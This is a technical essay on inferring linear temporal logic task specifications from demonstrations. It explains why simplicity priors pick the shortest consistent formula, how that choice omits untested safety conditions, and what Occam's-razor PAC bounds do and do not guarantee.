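# Simplicity priors and the choice among formulas consistent with demonstrations

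## What does it mean to pick the simplest formula that fits the demonstrations?

A task specification states what counts as carrying out a task correctly. Engineers who verify software or program robots often write specifications in a formal logic so that a machine can check whether a run meets them. Writing them by hand is tedious and error-prone. In their survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) describe the lack of usable specifications as a major bottleneck. Much research therefore tries to infer the specification from examples. Someone carries out the task a few times, a program records the runs, and a learner searches for a logical formula that is true of them.

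Many different formulas will be true of the same few demonstrations. Suppose a taxi driver picks up a passenger and then drives to the destination. Perhaps only the arrival mattered, or only the pick-up, or the order of the two. The usual solution is to choose the shortest formula that fits. A simplicity prior is a preference for shorter formulas that is set before seeing the data.

### Traces, operators and size

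The formulas are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences that came out of program verification in 1977. LTL originally covered only infinite sequences, but demonstrations are finite, so work on tasks mostly uses LTLf, the variant for finite sequences.

A trace is a finite sequence of steps, each listing the basic facts, or propositions, that are true at that step. For the taxi, let p stand for "the passenger is picked up" and g for "the taxi reaches the goal". Then {p};{g} is a two-step trace with the pick-up first and the arrival second, and {} is a step at which neither proposition is true. A demonstration is a trace that someone produces by carrying out the task, and it serves as a positive example. A negative example is a trace that the specification should rule out.

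Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators:

- X g ("next") is true when g holds at the following step, as in {p};{g}. On a trace of one step it is false, because there is no following step.
- F g ("eventually") is true when g holds now or at some later step, as in {};{};{g}.
- G p ("always") is true when p holds at every step to the end, as in {p};{p,g}.
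- p U g ("until") is true when g holds at some step and p holds at every step before it, as in {p};{p};{g}.

The operators can be nested. F(p ∧ F g) is true of a trace if p (the pick-up) holds at some step and g (the arrival) holds at that step or a later one.

A formula is consistent with a set of examples if it is true of every positive example and false of every negative one. Its size here is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, with a negated proposition such as ¬g counting as one node. For example, F g has size 2 and F(p ∧ F g) has size 5. Roy and Huang (2026) use this convention in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*; other authors count distinct subformulas or symbols, which changes some of the totals.

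### The smallest-formula problem

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) posed the problem of finding a minimal-size formula consistent with a finite set of positive traces and a finite set of negative traces, and much later work has adopted this formulation. Neider and Gavran used infinite, repeating traces but noted that their method adapts easily to finite ones. *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) treated the finite case directly.

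The problem is trivial if the formula need not be minimal. For each pair of a positive and a negative trace, one can use a chain of X operators to describe the first step at which they differ, then join the resulting formulas with "and" and "or". The result fits any sample in which no trace is labeled both positive and negative, but it does little more than restate the examples in logical notation. Neider and Gavran rightly call this overfitting. The construction does prove that a consistent formula exists for every such sample, so a search for the smallest one must end.

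Neider and Gavran search with a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a given propositional formula true. For a fixed size n, the learner builds a propositional formula with two groups of variables. The first group encodes an unknown LTL formula of size n by specifying the operator or proposition at each node and that node's children. The second records whether the subformula at each node holds at each step of each trace. Constraints make these records follow the meaning of the operators, and require the whole LTL formula to be true at the first step of every positive trace and false at the first step of every negative one. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, the learner reads an LTL formula off it. The learner tries n = 1, then n = 2, and so on, stopping at the first success, so no smaller formula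 fits the traces. Several formulas of that size may fit, and Neider and Gavran impose no preference among them, so the learner returns whichever one the solver finds.

Ghiorzi, Colledanchise and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, search without a solver by generating formulas in order of size and testing each against the sample until one fits. Roy and Huang also enumerate formulas, but they keep the whole version space, which is the set of all formulas in the searched class that are consistent with the examples so far. They take a smallest formula in this set as the first hypothesis, then remove any formula that misclassifies a new labelled trace.

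Either way, the time and memory needed rise steeply with formula size, because the number of formulas grows exponentially. In Roy and Huang's experiments with three propositions, enumerating up to size 8 produced as many as 5.1 million formulas. A single run up to size 9 produced 31.4 million and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, also find that full enumeration cannot go much beyond size 8.

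Better engineering will only partly solve the problem of finding small formulas. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, proved that deciding whether a consistent formula of size at most k exists is NP-complete, both for full LTL and for almost all of its fragments. Checking a proposed formula is quick, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

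An example from Bordais, Neider and Roy, in *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas*, illustrates why finding the shortest formula is hard. Given the sets {1,2,3}, {2,4} and {1,4}, the task is to find two numbers such that every set contains at least one of them. This is a case of the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. Each set becomes a positive example in which a proposition aᵢ holds for every member i of the set, and there is one negative example in which no aᵢ holds. The formula a₁ ∨ a₄, of size 3, separates the positive examples from the negative one because every set contains 1 or 4. A learner that could always find the shortest formula quickly could therefore solve the hitting set problem quickly. Bordais and colleagues trace the hardness to operators that join two formulas, such as "and", "or" and "until". The LTL problem becomes easy if "until" and its relatives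 are removed and the number of "and"s and "or"s has a fixed cap.

Many tools therefore look for a short formula rather than the shortest, and often return one that their search reached early. Neider and Gavran's second algorithm learns formulas from small subsets of the examples and combines them in a decision tree. About 70% of its outputs were as small as those of the exact method, but its outputs were 1.41 times larger on average, and a few were four times larger. Bathie and colleagues' tool Bolt enumerates formulas up to a fixed size and builds larger ones only by combining these with "and" and "or". In Neider and Roy's comparison of published methods, most methods that use constraint solvers guarantee a minimal formula, the fastest enumerative methods guarantee only that the formula fits the examples, and methods that use neural networks guarantee neither.

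### One demonstration and five candidates

Roy and Huang use the propositions p and g in Taxi, a standard test environment, where F g and F(p ∧ F g) are two of the specifications their learner has to recover. Suppose the learner has seen only the demonstration {p};{g}. The table lists five candidate formulas and shows how adding each of four traces separately as a negative example would affect them.

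| Formula | Meaning | Size | {} | {g} | {p} | {g};{p} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | anything goes | 1 | removed | removed | removed | removed |
| F g | the taxi reaches the goal | 2 | stays | removed | stays | removed |
| F p | a pick-up happens | 2 | stays | stays | removed | removed |
| ¬g U p | a pick-up happens, with no arrival before it | 3 | stays | stays | removed | stays |
| F(p ∧ F g) | a pick-up happens, and the taxi is at the goal then or later | 5 | stays | stays | stays | stays |

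All five formulas fit the demonstration. The formula `true` holds of every trace. F p holds because p is true at the first step, and F g holds because g is true at the second. ¬g U p holds because the pick-up happens at the first step, so there is no earlier step at which an arrival could violate the formula. F(p ∧ F g) holds because p is true at the first step and g follows.

With only this demonstration, the smallest-formula rule returns a formula of size 1, either the formula true, which fits any set of positive examples, or the proposition p, which fits because p holds at the first step. Adding {g}, an arrival without a passenger, as a negative example rules out true and F g. Adding {p}, a pick-up without an arrival, as a second negative example also rules out F p and ¬g U p. Of the five formulas, only F(p ∧ F g) remains.

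A learner would still not return it, because X g, of size 2, also fits all three traces. The goal happens to come at the second step of the demonstration, and neither negative trace has a second step. A further demonstration with a pause in it, {p};{};{g}, would rule out X g but not X true, which is also of size 2 and holds of any trace with at least two steps. Both demonstrations are longer than one step and both negative traces are not, so the simplest way to separate them is by length, which has nothing to do with taxis. Adding the negative trace {g};{p} would rule out X true. The search returns a formula of size 5 only when the examples have ruled out every smaller one, including many that would not occur to a person.

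### A rule, a prior probability or a bound

So far the learner has always chosen the shortest consistent formula, even over a rival only one symbol longer, until some example refutes it. A variant for unreliable labels strengthens this preference by allowing some errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper, defines the task as finding the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a chosen fraction of the traces. With a threshold of 10% and twenty traces, the learner may misclassify up to two of them to get a shorter formula.

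A softer version assigns each formula, before any data come in, a probability that falls with its length. Suppose each additional node halves it. The five candidates then start with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. If all that matters about the data is whether a formula fits them, the demonstration {p};{g} doesn't change these proportions, since all five fit, and F g remains eight times as probable as F(p ∧ F g). A learner that reports only its most probable formula behaves as it would under the hard rule. But the longer formula keeps some probability, so evidence that favours it without refuting F g can make it more probable. Mascle and colleagues list Bayesian inference, the general method of updating such probabilities, as a separate line of work on learning LTL.

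An upper bound on formula size also limits what a learner can find, though it may look like only a computational convenience. A learner that considers only formulas of size 4 or less will never find F(p ∧ F g), whatever the examples. The bound doesn't rank the formulas within it, so the learner needs another criterion to choose among them. Neider and Roy describe such a method for positive examples only, in which the user sets a maximum size and the learner chooses by a criterion other than length. Roy and Huang combine a bound with the hard rule, searching classes of limited size and starting from the smallest formula that fits. Their guarantee that the learner identifies the right specification holds only if that specification lies within the largest class searched. In their experiments, they set the bound one above the size of the true formula, which a real user would not know, and they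 acknowledge this as a limitation.

### Why authors prefer short formulas

The most commonly given reason for preferring the simplest formula is readability. Neider and Gavran want formulas that people can read, and they consider larger ones generally harder to understand. In one of their examples, a protocol for electing a leader among networked computers sometimes left different machines committed to different leaders. They took twenty orderings of events from an inconsistent run and twenty from a consistent one, described them with twelve propositions, and looked for the smallest formula that distinguished the two sets. The result was ¬recv(2,1) U comm(1), which means that node 1 committed before it had received any message from node 2, and an engineer can act on that immediately. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* makes the same argument for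 tolerating a few errors, since a larger formula might classify every trace correctly but be less useful because it is harder to understand.

Another reason to prefer simple formulas, and perhaps the more compelling one in practice, is that it makes the search tractable. Small formulas take the least computation to enumerate, and a learner that starts with them and stops at the first one that fits the demonstrations never has to check the millions of larger ones.

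Some authors claim more than this. Ghiorzi and colleagues, who use their learner to explain why a robot fails to fetch an object before its battery runs down, write that "the shorter the formula, the more general and clear it is" as an explanation. They cite Occam's razor, which they take to mean that the shortest explanation is most likely to be correct and to extend to further examples. Camacho and McIlraith similarly write that simpler models tend to generalize better.

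The points about readability and search do not settle whether the shortest formula is the right one. Generality does bear on that question, because it concerns traces that nobody has recorded yet. Neider and Gavran contrast their aim with that of statistical learning theory and ask only for a formula that makes no mistakes on the given examples. That is enough for the leader election, since the engineer wants to know how forty known runs differ. A robot that takes its task from the formula needs more, because it will have to act in situations that the examples did not include.

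## Why does the shortest formula leave out conditions that training never tested?

Suppose that someone wants φ ∧ c, where φ is the main task and c is a further condition. For the taxi, φ could be F g, "reach the goal", and c could be G ¬r, "never run a red light". A learner that looks for the smallest consistent formula can return φ ∧ c only if at least one negative example tests c separately from φ. The proof is short:

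1. Every positive example satisfies φ ∧ c, so it also satisfies φ. Positive examples therefore never refute φ.
2. Every negative example violates φ ∧ c. If it violates φ, then φ classifies it correctly. Only a negative example that satisfies φ and violates c can refute φ.
3. If the sample contains no such example, φ is consistent with the whole sample. Since φ is smaller than φ ∧ c (by the size of c plus one node for the "and"), φ ∧ c is not the smallest consistent formula.

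For the taxi, the learner needs a run that goes through a red light, still reaches the goal and is labeled negative. A run in which the taxi goes through a red light and then breaks down doesn't help, because F g already rejects it.

One such example is necessary but may not be enough. It refutes φ, but another small formula may still fit, as X g did in the earlier taxi example. Without such an example, the learner may return a formula even smaller than φ.

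The argument also holds when c is not a separate part of the formula. F(p ∧ F g) cannot be split into "F g and something else" just by deleting symbols, but it implies F g, which is shorter. So F g remains a candidate unless a negative example satisfies it and violates F(p ∧ F g). Such an example would have to contain an arrival with no pick-up at or before it.

The same argument applies to every condition. If a specification joins k conditions with "and", each condition needs a negative example that violates it and satisfies all the others. No trace can do this for two conditions at once, so the learner needs at least k negative examples. *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things* (Chesani, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2021) gives a small sample in Declare, a language of ready-made rules for business processes. EXISTENCE(a) requires activity a to occur, and RESPONSE(a,b)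 requires b to follow whenever a occurs. The positive trace is ab, and the negative traces are a, b and ba. If only these two types of rule are available, the smallest set that separates the traces is EXISTENCE(a) together with RESPONSE(a,b). Among the rules that ab satisfies, only EXISTENCE(a) rejects b, and only RESPONSE(a,b) rejects ba. Without the negative trace b, RESPONSE(a,b) alone would be enough, and the smallest set would no longer require a to occur.

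A learner that tolerates errors needs more examples. If it may misclassify two of twenty traces, it can drop condition c even when two negative examples test c, so it needs at least three such examples.

### Positive examples only

If all the examples are positive, no example can satisfy φ but violate c. The learner therefore drops c, and by the same reasoning it doesn't need φ either. A positive example can rule out only a formula that is too strict, so `true` still fits no matter how many demonstrations there are.

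Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, call the problem ill-posed for this reason. They also cite Gold's 1967 result that for some classes of models, including LTLf formulas, no learner can always identify the right one from positive examples, even with an unlimited supply. They address the problem by adding a preference for strict formulas, which changes the rule for choosing a formula but adds no evidence.

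People still try to learn from positive examples because negative ones can be hard to get. Roy and colleagues mention medical devices and self-driving cars, where recording a failure could mean injuring a patient or hitting a pedestrian. They add that someone who has only a working system to observe can record only what that system does. This suggests that the more harm a violation does, the less likely it is that anyone has recorded one, so safety requirements are more likely to go untested than matters of convenience. A person can often write down a bad trace or run it in a simulator without causing an accident, but they have to think of it first.

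### How a condition goes untested

Sometimes the environment makes a violation impossible. In *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe an analyst who wants to recover a program's specification from its runs. Two processes share a critical section, a stretch of code that only one of them may execute at a time. Each process raises a flag, waits until the other's flag is down, enters the critical section and lowers its flag on leaving. The analyst wants to learn G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), "the two processes are never in the critical section together". Given a recorded run as a positive example, an existing learner may instead return a1₀, which means only that process 0 is at its first line when the run starts. Zhang and colleagues note that more traces may not help, because every run starts that way.

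Recording more runs cannot restore the missing condition either. A process keeps its flag up while it is in the critical section, so the other process cannot get past its waiting line. The program therefore never violates mutual exclusion, and no recording of it can supply the negative example needed for the argument above.

In other cases a violation could easily occur, but nobody has labelled one. Another example from Zhang and colleagues has a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. The log holds one positive trace, A, B, B and so on, and one negative trace, B, R, R and so on. The developer wants the robot not to get stuck in R. Zhang and colleagues give A ∧ X(G B), "start in A and then stay in B", as a formula that a tool might learn from this log. A learner that insists on the smallest formula would return even less. The formula A, of size 1, is true at the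 first step of the positive trace and false at the first step of the negative one. (So is ¬B.)

The log contains a negative trace that ends in R, but that trace also starts in B, and the starting place gives the shorter explanation. One more negative trace, A, R, R and so on, would rule out every formula of size 1. Three formulas of size 2 would then fit: X B, X ¬R and G ¬R. The last formula keeps the robot out of R altogether, which is close to what the developer wanted, but all three are the same size, so the learner would still have no basis for choosing it over the other two.

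A conditional rule can also go untested because its trigger never occurs. Suppose the taxi should pull over whenever a siren sounds, which in LTLf is G(s → F y). A trace violates this rule only if a siren sounds and the taxi doesn't pull over at that step or later. If no example contains a siren, every example, positive or negative, satisfies the rule. Adding the rule lengthens the formula without excluding any example, so the smallest-formula learner leaves it out.

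An LTLf formula is true both when a trace triggers and obeys the rule and when the trace never triggers it. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (Norouzifar and van der Aalst, 2025) distinguishes these cases by splitting each rule into an activation condition and a target condition. A trace violates the rule if the activation occurs and the target condition fails, satisfies it if both hold, and satisfies it vacuously if the activation never occurs. In the paper's order-handling example, a rule that picking items must come immediately after assembling the package cannot be evaluated on an order with no assembly step. The method passes all three outcomes to the learner as separate features.

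Engineers who check finished systems against specifications have long known about the same problem. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces its first formal definition to Beatty and Bryant, who called it antecedent failure in 1994. In antecedent failure, a rule of the form "always, if p then q" passes on a system in which p can never happen. Later authors extended the idea from conditional rules to temporal formulas in general.

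These situations can overlap. A siren may be missing because the training environment has none, or because nobody drove long enough to hear one. The situations also differ in how much evidence the demonstrations contain. When an environment enforces a pick-up before every delivery, the pick-up appears in every successful demonstration. A learner that scored formulas by how closely they fit the demonstrations could use that pattern, even though the smallest-formula rule ignores it. When no siren ever sounds, the demonstrations contain no evidence about how to respond to one. The opposite rule, G(s → G ¬y), "once a siren sounds, never pull over", is true of the same traces, so even a learner required to include some rule about sirens could not tell from the examples which one to include.

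### Equivalence relative to an environment

Roy and Huang have a definition that covers the case in which the environment rules out every violation. A feasible trace is a trace that can occur in a given environment E. Two formulas are equivalent relative to E if they agree on every feasible trace. Write L(φ) for the set of traces of which φ is true and L(E) for the set of feasible traces. Then φ and ψ are equivalent relative to E when

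L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅,

where △ collects the traces of which exactly one of the two formulas is true. Formulas that agree on all traces are equivalent relative to any environment. The converse fails, because two formulas can differ on traces that E never produces.

For instance, every run of the program with two processes satisfies a1₀, mutual exclusion and `true`, so all three are equivalent relative to that program. In Office world, a grid of rooms that Roy and Huang use as a test environment, the agent always starts in an unmarked cell, so any formula that requires it to start in a marked one is equivalent to `false`.

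In Taxi, a real part of the task disappears this way. There p holds while the passenger is in the taxi, and g holds once the taxi has delivered the passenger. Every trace begins with {}, because the passenger is still waiting, and a typical successful trace is {};{};{p};{p};{g}. As before, any trace that satisfies F(p ∧ F g) also satisfies F g. Conversely, in any feasible trace that satisfies F g, the taxi has delivered the passenger at some step. It cannot deliver a passenger who never got in, so p held at an earlier step and the trace also satisfies F(p ∧ F g). The two formulas therefore agree on every feasible trace, as Roy and Huang note.

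The trace {g}, which separated the two formulas when any sequence of steps was allowed, cannot occur in Taxi. F g therefore fits any set of runs a teacher labels exactly when F(p ∧ F g) does. The only remaining difference is length, 2 against 5, so the smallest-formula learner never returns F(p ∧ F g), the formula that includes the pick-up. The softer prior, which halves with each node, gives eight-to-one odds in favour of F g, and no number of Taxi runs will change those odds as long as only fit counts.

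DoorKey, another of Roy and Huang's environments, has a locked door that the agent can open only with a key. Let o mean that the door is open and k that the agent is carrying the key. One of their specifications for DoorKey is ¬o U k, which requires the agent to get the key and forbids an open door before then. Since the lock already prevents the door from opening early, the formula agrees with F k on every feasible trace. F k is one node shorter and omits the condition on the door.

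### What a complete search can identify

Roy and Huang also prove how much a learner can infer in such an environment. Their learner can ask a teacher to label traces it chooses, which gives it an advantage over one that receives a fixed set of examples. It compares its current hypothesis with a rival formula and looks for a feasible trace on which the two disagree. It asks for the label if it finds one, and discards the rival if none exists.

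The theorem's two main conditions are that the intended formula belongs to the class the learner searches and that the search finds a feasible distinguishing trace whenever one exists. If the learner also keeps comparing until it has dealt with every rival, it ends with a formula equivalent to the intended one relative to the environment. If the formulas in the class fall into N groups, each consisting of formulas that agree on all feasible traces, the learner needs at most N − 1 questions after its initial examples.

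Formulas in the same group classify every feasible trace alike, so a label rules out either the whole group or none of it. The intended formula determines the labels, so its group is never ruled out. Each question concerns a trace on which the hypothesis and its rival disagree, so either answer rules out at least one group. When no remaining formula disagrees with the hypothesis on any feasible trace, the hypothesis must be in the same group as the intended formula.

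A complete search is possible because Roy and Huang describe the environment as a finite set of states with fixed transitions. After each step of a trace, the search rewrites both formulas into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. There are only finitely many combinations of an environment state and two rewritten formulas, so the search can explore them all. In Taxi, the steps before the pick-up leave F g and F(p ∧ F g) unchanged. A step {p} also leaves F g unchanged but turns the longer formula into F g ∨ F(p ∧ F g), which is equivalent to F g, so the two formulas give the same result from then on. Their results could have differed only if {g} had occurred before any {p}, which no transition of the environment allows.

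The guarantee applies only to the group, not to the choice of a formula within it. Two teachers, one who wants F g and one who wants F(p ∧ F g), would answer every possible question about a Taxi run in the same way. A learner that sees only their answers cannot tell them apart, whatever kind of formula it prefers. The ambiguity therefore exists regardless of the preference for short formulas, which resolves it by always dropping the pick-up. This is not a mistake within Taxi, where Roy and Huang count F g as a success. It becomes one only if the formula is used in an environment where the taxi can be marked as having delivered a passenger it never carried.

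Failing to find a distinguishing trace proves equivalence only if the search was complete. Roy and Huang warn that randomly sampling feasible traces does not prove equivalence. The environment may seem to enforce a condition when violations are merely rare, and a better search could then still find the example the learner needs.

Earlier research on reward machines ran into a similar limit. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads the events in a task and outputs rewards. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) infer the machine with the fewest states that fits the rewards observed so far, which they describe as an Occam's razor strategy. They concede in a footnote that several machines can encode the same rewards. Such machines agree on every event sequence that the environment permits but may differ on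 others. Xu and colleagues assume a unique machine to simplify the exposition, but say their algorithm works without this assumption. The theorem in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) guarantees a machine equivalent to the true one on all sequences that the environment permits, which is enough for an agent that will act only in the environment where it learned.

### Short does not mean permissive

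All the omissions so far, apart from the robot's, made the formula accept more traces than it should. It is easy to conclude that a shorter formula is always a looser one, and this is wrong. One formula is stricter than another if it accepts only some of the traces that the other accepts and no additional ones; the other is then more permissive. Length is a property of how someone writes a formula down, while strictness depends on which traces it accepts. Deleting a symbol can change strictness either way:

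| Longer formula | Shorter formula | Effect of shortening |
|---|---|---|
| φ ∧ c | φ | more permissive |
| G p | p | more permissive |
| φ ∨ d | φ | stricter |
| F p | p | stricter |
| X p | p | neither: each accepts traces that the other rejects |

(The table assumes traces of at least one step and parts that make some difference to what the formula accepts.)

The simplest case is the pair p and F p. The formula p requires a pick-up at the first step, while F p allows it at any step. Suppose the intended specification is F p, the positive example is {p};{g} and the negative example is {}. The smallest consistent formula is p. It is the only formula of size 1 that fits, because `true` and ¬g accept the negative trace, while g and ¬p reject the positive one. But p includes a requirement that nobody intended, so it would reject {};{p};{g}, in which the taxi spends one step driving to the passenger.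 If that trace is added as a second positive example, p no longer fits, and F p becomes one of the smallest formulas that do.

Zhang and colleagues' robot makes both errors. The formula A accepts a run that starts in A and then stays in the dangerous region forever. It also rejects a run that starts in B and never goes near R.

The shortest formula can also leave out alternatives, for the same reason it leaves out conditions but with the roles of positive and negative examples reversed. Let the intended formula be φ ∨ d. The shorter formula φ rejects every negative example, because negative examples violate both φ and d, so it fits the sample unless some positive example satisfies d and violates φ. Suppose passengers may pay by cash or by card, and everyone in the demonstrations pays by card. If the negative examples are rides that nobody paid for, a formula that requires payment by card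 fits the sample and is shorter than one that also allows cash. To keep an alternative, the learner needs a demonstration that relies on it, whereas to keep a requirement, it needs a negative example that breaks only that requirement.

Chesani and colleagues treat generality and simplicity as separate criteria and let the user decide which to optimise. In Declare, the rule that a process must start with activity a is stricter than the rule that a must occur somewhere. Each is a single rule, so a learner that counts rules scores them equally. Both may classify every recorded trace correctly but classify some unrecorded traces differently.

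## What does Occam's razor guarantee about new cases?

Some researchers who prefer short formulas cite Occam's razor and expect the shortest formula to extend to further examples. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) proved a version of this in *Occam's Razor*. They showed that any fast method for finding a nearly smallest hypothesis consistent with the data is a good learner by Leslie Valiant's 1984 standard, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. This standard requires that the learner, with high probability, have a low error rate on new cases from the same source as the training cases. It is useful that the theorem covers nearly smallest hypotheses, because many tools find a short formula but not necessarily the shortest.

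### Counting the formulas

The core of the argument is counting formulas. Let H be a finite class of formulas, such as all those up to size 8. Suppose a process draws traces independently from a fixed distribution D, and a teacher labels each trace correctly. The error of a formula is the probability that it disagrees with the teacher on a trace drawn from D.

1. Take a formula whose error is greater than ε. It agrees with the teacher on one random trace with probability less than 1 − ε, and on m independent traces with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
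2. H contains at most |H| formulas this bad. The probability that at least one of them fits all m traces is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
3. Set this equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every formula in H that fits the m traces has an error of at most

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Roy and Huang's experiments supply realistic values for |H|. With δ = 0.05, the bound requires the following numbers of traces:

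| Formulas searched | Number of formulas | Traces for error ≤ 5% | Traces for error ≤ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to size 6 | 55,800 | 279 | 1,393 |
| up to size 8 | 5.1 million | 369 | 1,845 |
| up to size 9 | 31.4 million | 406 | 2,026 |

The second class is about 91 times as large as the first but needs only 90 more traces at the 5% level, because the number of traces needed grows with the logarithm of the class size. These figures are also higher than necessary, because they are based on every formula the program generated, including many that mean the same thing. Formulas that agree on every trace D can produce have the same error, so they could count as one.

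The three steps don't use a formula's length, so the bound applies equally to the shortest and longest formulas in H that fit the traces. It holds even if the intended formula isn't in H. However, someone must choose H before seeing the traces, since a class chosen afterwards could always include a formula made to fit them.

If the labels contain errors, the guarantee requires many more traces. A learner that tolerates some misclassified traces needs every formula's error rate on the sample to be close to its true error rate. For the class of 5.1 million formulas, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this to within 5 percentage points after 3,827 traces, again with δ = 0.05. That is about ten times as many as before, because the number of traces required now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

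Sterkenburg points out in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: The Core Argument* (2023) that guarantees of this kind describe what to expect before anyone draws the sample. The 95% confidence therefore describes how reliable the procedure is, which is not quite the same as a 95% probability that the particular formula it returned is a good one.

### Weighting formulas by length

Length comes in once the formulas no longer share the risk equally. The derivation above allows each formula the same small probability, δ/|H|, of being bad and fitting by luck. Suppose instead that each formula h receives a weight w(h), fixed in advance, and that all the weights add up to at most 1. Allow h a probability of w(h)·δ. The total is still at most δ, and the same steps show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every formula that fits has an error of at most

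(ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

A code provides suitable weights. Write each formula with its operators first, so that F(p ∧ F g) becomes F ∧ p F g. With three propositions there are at most 15 different symbols, counting a negated proposition as one, so four bits are enough for each symbol. No complete formula is the beginning of another in this notation. If someone tossed a coin for each bit, a formula with a code of ℓ bits would come up first with probability 2^(−ℓ). Since only one formula can come up first, these probabilities add up to at most 1. Using them as weights turns the bound into

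(ℓ · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If a formula fits all 369 traces, the limit on its error is 2.3% for F g (8 bits), 4.6% for F(p ∧ F g) (20 bits), and 6.8% for a formula of size 8. Each extra node divides a formula's prior weight by 16. The milder prior, which halves the weight with each node, would not work here because there are so many long formulas that their weights would add up to more than 1.

The bound holds whatever the teacher has in mind, even if the intended formula is long. In the derivation, a formula's weight is only its share of the permitted risk, not its probability of being true. Short formulas get a better limit because there are few of them. If one of a few hundred candidates fits 369 traces, luck is a poor explanation, but among billions of candidates a bad formula has many more chances to fit by luck. If the intended formula is long, the traces will tend to rule out the short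 ones, and the learner will end up with a long formula and a weaker guarantee.

The weights could also favour something other than simplicity. If, before seeing any traces, someone gave half the total weight to one particular 40-node formula, they would get a limit of 1% for it after 369 traces. Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization* (2025) gives a more general theorem that puts weights on whole classes of hypotheses. Here too, the user has to choose the classes and their order.

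### New traces from the same source

The bound limits error under D, the distribution that produced the training traces. The formula can misclassify traces that D never produces without increasing that error.

In Taxi, F g and F(p ∧ F g) agree on every feasible trace. If the teacher wants F(p ∧ F g), the error of F g is zero for any distribution of Taxi runs, so the bound holds for F g after any number of training traces. At a depot where a fault marks every ride as delivered and no passenger ever gets in, every trace is {g}, which had probability zero in training. F g accepts this trace and the intended formula rejects it, so the error of F g there is 100%.

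If the distribution of traces changes after training but no trace becomes more than k times as likely, the error can grow by a factor of at most k. When k is ten, for example, a 1% limit on the error becomes a 10% limit. If a trace that was impossible in training can occur later, no such k exists.

The guarantee is also weak for conditions that the training traces rarely test. Suppose that in one ride out of a thousand, a siren sounds and the taxi fails to pull over, while everything else goes well. A sample of 369 rides has a 69% chance of containing no such ride. If it contains none, the learner can drop the siren rule and still misclassify only 0.1% of rides, far below the permitted 5%. Every misclassified ride counts equally toward the bound, whether the taxi blocked an ambulance or took an odd route. Roy and Huang ran into the same problem in their environments, where some formulas not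 equivalent to the target had an estimated error of at most 0.2% on random runs.

The guarantee is even less useful when the examples are demonstrations. If the demonstrations are all correct, D gives no probability to violations, so even the formula `true` has zero error and satisfies the bound.

Demonstrations can also violate the assumption of independence. Twenty runs by one driver on one afternoon share the same traffic and habits, so they carry less information than twenty independent runs. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann's criticism of these results, calls PAC learning a constrained environment because it assumes noiseless samples that are independent and identically distributed.

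### Smallest concepts and their rivals

The learner's preference among formulas that fit matters when the class has no limit on size, even though the finite-class bound covers any formula that fits. The clearest results come from the neighbouring field of description logics, which are languages for defining categories of things by their properties and relations, such as "a film with an actor who won a prize". In *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts*, ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023) study a method they call bounded fitting. Like Neider and Gavran's search for LTL formulas, it searches definitions in order of size and returns the first that fits the labelled examples.

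ten Cate and colleagues prove that bounded fitting is sample-efficient, meaning that the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In fact the number grows linearly with the size of the target definition. The proof is another count. The target itself fits the examples, so the learner never returns anything larger than the target. The number of definitions up to that size grows exponentially with the size, and its logarithm therefore grows linearly. The result holds for any description logic, and also if the learner doubles its size limit each round instead of raising it by one.

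Three other learners work in EL, a simple description logic that builds definitions from category names, "and", and "is related by r to something that is C". One always returns the most specific definition that fits the examples, if there is one, another always returns the most general, and the third returns a definition with the least nesting of relations. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that no polynomial number of examples is enough for any of the three to generalize reliably to new cases, even without an ontology of background knowledge.

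The most specific definition describes everything that the training examples have in common, including patterns that have nothing to do with the target. In the proof by ten Cate and colleagues, the target is a single category name, A, and all the examples are positive. Each example is an object in A with a different bundle of chains attached. Every example outside the training set lacks at least one pattern that the training examples share, so the learner wrongly rejects it. With chains of 20 steps there are already 184,756 possible examples, all equally likely, and the learner has to see half of them to bring its error down to 50%. Bounded fitting returns a definition of one symbol and makes no errors.

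Choosing the least-nested definition does not preserve the guarantee, even though shallow nesting is a kind of simplicity. A definition with little nesting can still be extremely wide, so a limit on depth leaves an enormous number of candidates. Choosing the definition with the fewest relations does preserve the guarantee. The guarantee depends on whether the measure of simplicity keeps the number of candidates small.

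Small differences in the search can matter as much. Ten Cate and colleagues compare two learners that start from the definition that covers everything and make it more specific step by step. One can move at each step to any more specific definition up to about twice the current size, and it is sample-efficient. The other can move only to the nearest more specific definitions. It isn't sample-efficient, because its search ends at a most general definition whenever one exists.

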